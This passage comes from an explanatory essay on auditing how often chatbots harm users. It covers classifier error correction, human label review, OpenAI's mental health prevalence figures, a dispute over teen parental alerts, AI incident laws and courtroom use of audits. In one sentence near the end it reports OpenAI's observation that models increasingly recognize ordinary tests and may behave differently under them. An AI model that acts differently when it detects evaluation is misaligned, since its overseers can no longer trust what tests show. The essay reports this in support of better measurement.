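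### Have people check the labels

Nobody can read millions of conversations, so companies use classifiers, but even a good classifier can badly misestimate how often a rare harm occurs. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are harmful, and a classifier catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. It flags 900 harmful conversations and 4,995 harmless ones. The total of 5,895 is about 0.59 percent of all conversations, nearly six times the true rate of 0.1 percent.

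An auditor who knows the error rates can work backwards. Let s be the share of true cases that the classifier catches and f the share of other records that it wrongly flags. Then

true rate = (reported rate − f)/(s − f)

With the figures in the example, the true rate is (0.5895 − 0.5)/(90 − 0.5), with everything in percent, or 0.1 percent. The correction works only if f is known very precisely. If the auditor thinks f is 0.55 percent when it is 0.5, she estimates a true rate of 0.04 percent, less than half the right answer. Measuring f to within 0.05 percentage points would require people to check about 76,000 harmless conversations.

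Having people read some of the flagged conversations is cheaper. If they read a random 500 of the 5,895 and find that 76 are harmful, then about 900 of all the flagged conversations are harmful, give or take 190. Harmful conversations that the classifier missed are harder to find. Reading 5,000 of the unflagged conversations would probably turn up none, and by the rule of three, up to about 600 could still remain. The auditor could then report between 700 and 1,700 harmful conversations. That range is wide, but it is more useful to a regulator than the count of 5,895 flags.

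Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable errors cancel out when an analyst compares two periods. False flags do cancel out when the analyst subtracts one rate from the other, but they still distort the percentage change. If the true rate in the example halves to 0.05 percent, the reported rate falls only from 0.59 to 0.54 percent, so a company that had halved the harm would appear to have cut it by about 8 percent.

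The study by McBain and colleagues shows that a margin of error can mislead when it leaves out classifier errors. The margin on their 4.90 percent figure is only about 0.05 percentage points because it covers only the random variation from sampling. They tested their classifier against human labels on 370 conversations and found that it caught 87 percent of the mental health conversations and correctly left 95 percent of the others unflagged. If it wrongly flags 5 percent of the others, false flags alone would produce a figure of about 5 percent, and the corrected rate would be roughly zero. With only 370 test conversations, the rate of false flags is uncertain, and the corrected figure could be as high as 2.7 percent.

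The test sample is also puzzling because the accuracy figures imply that the classifier flagged about 14 percent of the 370 conversations, nearly three times its rate in the full set. Its error rates might therefore differ in the full set. An auditor should test the classifier on conversations like the ones it will sort.

Human reviewers make mistakes too. McBain's two reviewers disagreed on 22 of the 370 conversations. Clinicians who judged whether ChatGPT's answers to distressed users were acceptable agreed with each other only 71 to 77 percent of the time. An audit of such answers could report both the share that every reviewer calls harmful and the share that at least one does. The work is also grim, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages.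 Reviewing a few thousand randomly chosen conversations is manageable, but it would not help the users in the millions of conversations left out of the sample.

### How far to trust OpenAI's estimates

The best-known prevalence figures for a chatbot come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It reports that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time (Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*), so those shares equal about 560,000 and 1.2 million people.

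OpenAI acknowledged the main weakness, explaining that it has to tolerate some false cases to catch enough true ones, and that for rare conditions even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. But it gave no margin of error or error rates for its classifier, and it did not say whether it had corrected its figures for classifier errors. The table shows what the true figures would be if it had made no correction, assuming that the classifier catches 90 percent of true cases.

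| Other users wrongly flagged | Suicidal planning | Psychosis or mania |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17% (1.3 million) | 0.08% (620,000) |
| 0.02% | 0.14% (1.2 million) | 0.06% (440,000) |
| 0.05% | 0.11% (890,000) | 0.02% (180,000) |
| 0.07% | 0.09% (710,000) | None |

A classifier that wrongly flagged seven users in 10,000 could account for the whole psychosis figure. The estimates could also be too low. If the classifier catches only half of the people planning suicide and flags no one wrongly, the true figure is 0.30 percent, or 2.4 million people.

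If clinicians confirmed that 15,000 randomly chosen users showed none of these signs, and the classifier had flagged none of them, the rule of three would put the rate of false flags below about 0.02 percent with 95 percent confidence. That would be a lot of work, but OpenAI had more than 170 clinicians helping with this research. A review of only 2,000 random users would settle little, because even if clinicians found no psychosis in their chats, the true rate could still be 0.15 percent, twice OpenAI's estimate.

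OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, reports more than 900 million weekly users but no new rates. The study by McBain and colleagues is the closest thing to an independent check, but it measures something broader, in conversations that people had agreed to make public, so it can't confirm or refute OpenAI's figures. An outside auditor would have to check OpenAI's records herself.

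### Let the company answer

The Duran judgment was overturned because the trial court refused to hear the other side's evidence. An auditor can avoid that mistake by showing the company how the sample was drawn, how each case was labeled and why, and by changing the estimate when a challenge succeeds. The company should raise any objection to the method before it knows the results. Judge van Keulen applied a stricter version of this rule when she barred Anthropic from later calling its own sample unrepresentative.

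A dispute in October 2026 shows the problem with testing an AI product before the parties agree on a method. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports tests with more than 4,000 prompts, some of them sent before OpenAI introduced its teen mode. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and the parents' accounts received no alerts. OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have ended too soon. Common Sense Media, the nonprofit behind the tests, answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough and that none had produced a timely alert. Only accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations produced one (凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese news report relaying Reuters).

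An agreed waiting period would have prevented most of this argument. The sample was also small. Even if every account had been ready, a dozen tests without a timely alert would be consistent with alerts that work about one time in five. OpenAI could settle this from its own records by randomly sampling a few hundred linked teen accounts with flagged conversations and checking how many parents it alerted and how quickly.

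OpenAI's own figures need the same scrutiny. On the day the tests came out, the company reported that nearly half of the teenagers who saw a reminder to take a break paused or ended the conversation within five minutes. We can infer little about the reminders' effect without knowing how many would have stopped anyway. OpenAI could measure the difference by withholding the reminder from a random tenth of eligible conversations.

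### What the law requires

None of the main AI incident laws requires a random sample. The EU's AI Act comes closest to a general duty to look for harm. Companies that sell high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, will have to monitor them after sale and report serious incidents to national authorities. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Mengesha and colleagues found that the monitoring rules do not specify how to analyze the data, and that nobody has to combine or publish the incident reports.

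California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, and New York's, which starts in 2027, apply only to a handful of developers. They cover catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model, so a developer whose chatbot gives millions of people slightly bad advice would not have to report it. California's separate law on companion chatbots, as passed in 2025, will make operators report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. This counts the company's actions, so an operator whose chatbot fails to detect suicidal users will report fewer referrals than one whose chatbot detects them.

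The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to undergo an independent audit every year. They must also publish the accuracy and possible error rate of their content moderation software, information that OpenAI's figures lack. But the auditor checks whether the company meets its duties under the Act and doesn't have to estimate how many people the service harmed. The company also chooses and pays its auditor, as Facebook did with PwC. A chatbot falls under these rules only if it counts as a platform or search engine.

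AI companies have recently agreed to give outside assessors more access. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organizations may publish on their own, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements are voluntary, so an assessor could sample users' conversations only if the company agreed. Redaction could also matter more for a prevalence estimate than for other findings, because readers could not turn a rate into a number of people if the company treated its total number of conversations as confidential.

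Companies can already do most of the technical work. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes representative recent conversations, removes the last answer from each and has an unreleased model write a new one. OpenAI uses the results to predict how often the model will misbehave, then checks the prediction after release by running the same measurement on real conversations. OpenAI notes that models increasingly recognize ordinary tests, which can change their behavior, and that tests built from real conversations are harder to recognize.

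The method replaces only one answer in each conversation, so it could miss harm that builds up over many answers. OpenAI also chooses the definitions, and in a related study it used another of its own models as the judge. A regulator could set the definitions, pick the random numbers used to draw the sample and have its own reviewers check some of the labels, while the company does the computing and keeps the conversations on its own servers.

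### What an audit can prove in court

In an American court, an expert would normally have to present the audit and answer questions about it. In Daubert v. Merrell Dow (1993), the Supreme Court listed a method's known or potential error rate among the factors judges should consider before letting a jury hear expert testimony based on it. An audit that reports its classifier's errors is therefore more likely to reach a jury, as well as more accurate.

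Audits are best at proving how a system behaves. They can show that a hiring tool lowers older applicants' scores, or that a chatbot often responds poorly to people who mention suicide. Under the reasoning in Tyson Foods, class members could share that evidence if each would need it in an individual suit. Audits can also show that a company knew about a problem, if the company received the results and changed nothing.

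An audit can give a regulator the kind of number that the New Mexico jurors had to guess. In the example where the sample had 250 harmful answers, a state that took the low end of the range, much as Medicare does, would count 4,400 violations in the high-risk group. At $5,000 per violation, the state could ask for $22 million.

The audit cannot identify which people outside the sample got harmful answers. The reviewers found 250 harmful answers, and about 4,750 more are among the other 95,000 high-risk conversations. But a court can use the audit to decide where to search. At five minutes each, reading all 95,000 would take about 7,900 hours, or four people working for a year. A large company could afford that, and the search would find most of the people who got a harmful answer. Searching the 9.9 million ordinary conversations the same way would take more than 400 people working for a year.

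Even a complete list would show only who received a bad answer, not how it affected them. A California court has coordinated mental health cases against OpenAI into a single proceeding, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have said they will file more. An audit might show that ChatGPT often failed suicidal users and that OpenAI knew it. Each family would still need the log of its relative's conversations and evidence that those conversations contributed to what happened. A low rate of harmful answers would not defend OpenAI against a family that has such a log, because even an answer that occurs once in a million conversations reaches someone.

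Publishing an audit exposes a company to legal risk. The eight states suing OpenAI appear to be relying partly on the company's own disclosures, and the AI Incident Database has an entry based on OpenAI's statement about suicidal users. A company that never measures how often its chatbot harms people has no such figures to hand over. As long as audits are voluntary, the law gives companies a reason not to measure harm, and a legal duty to audit would remove that reason.
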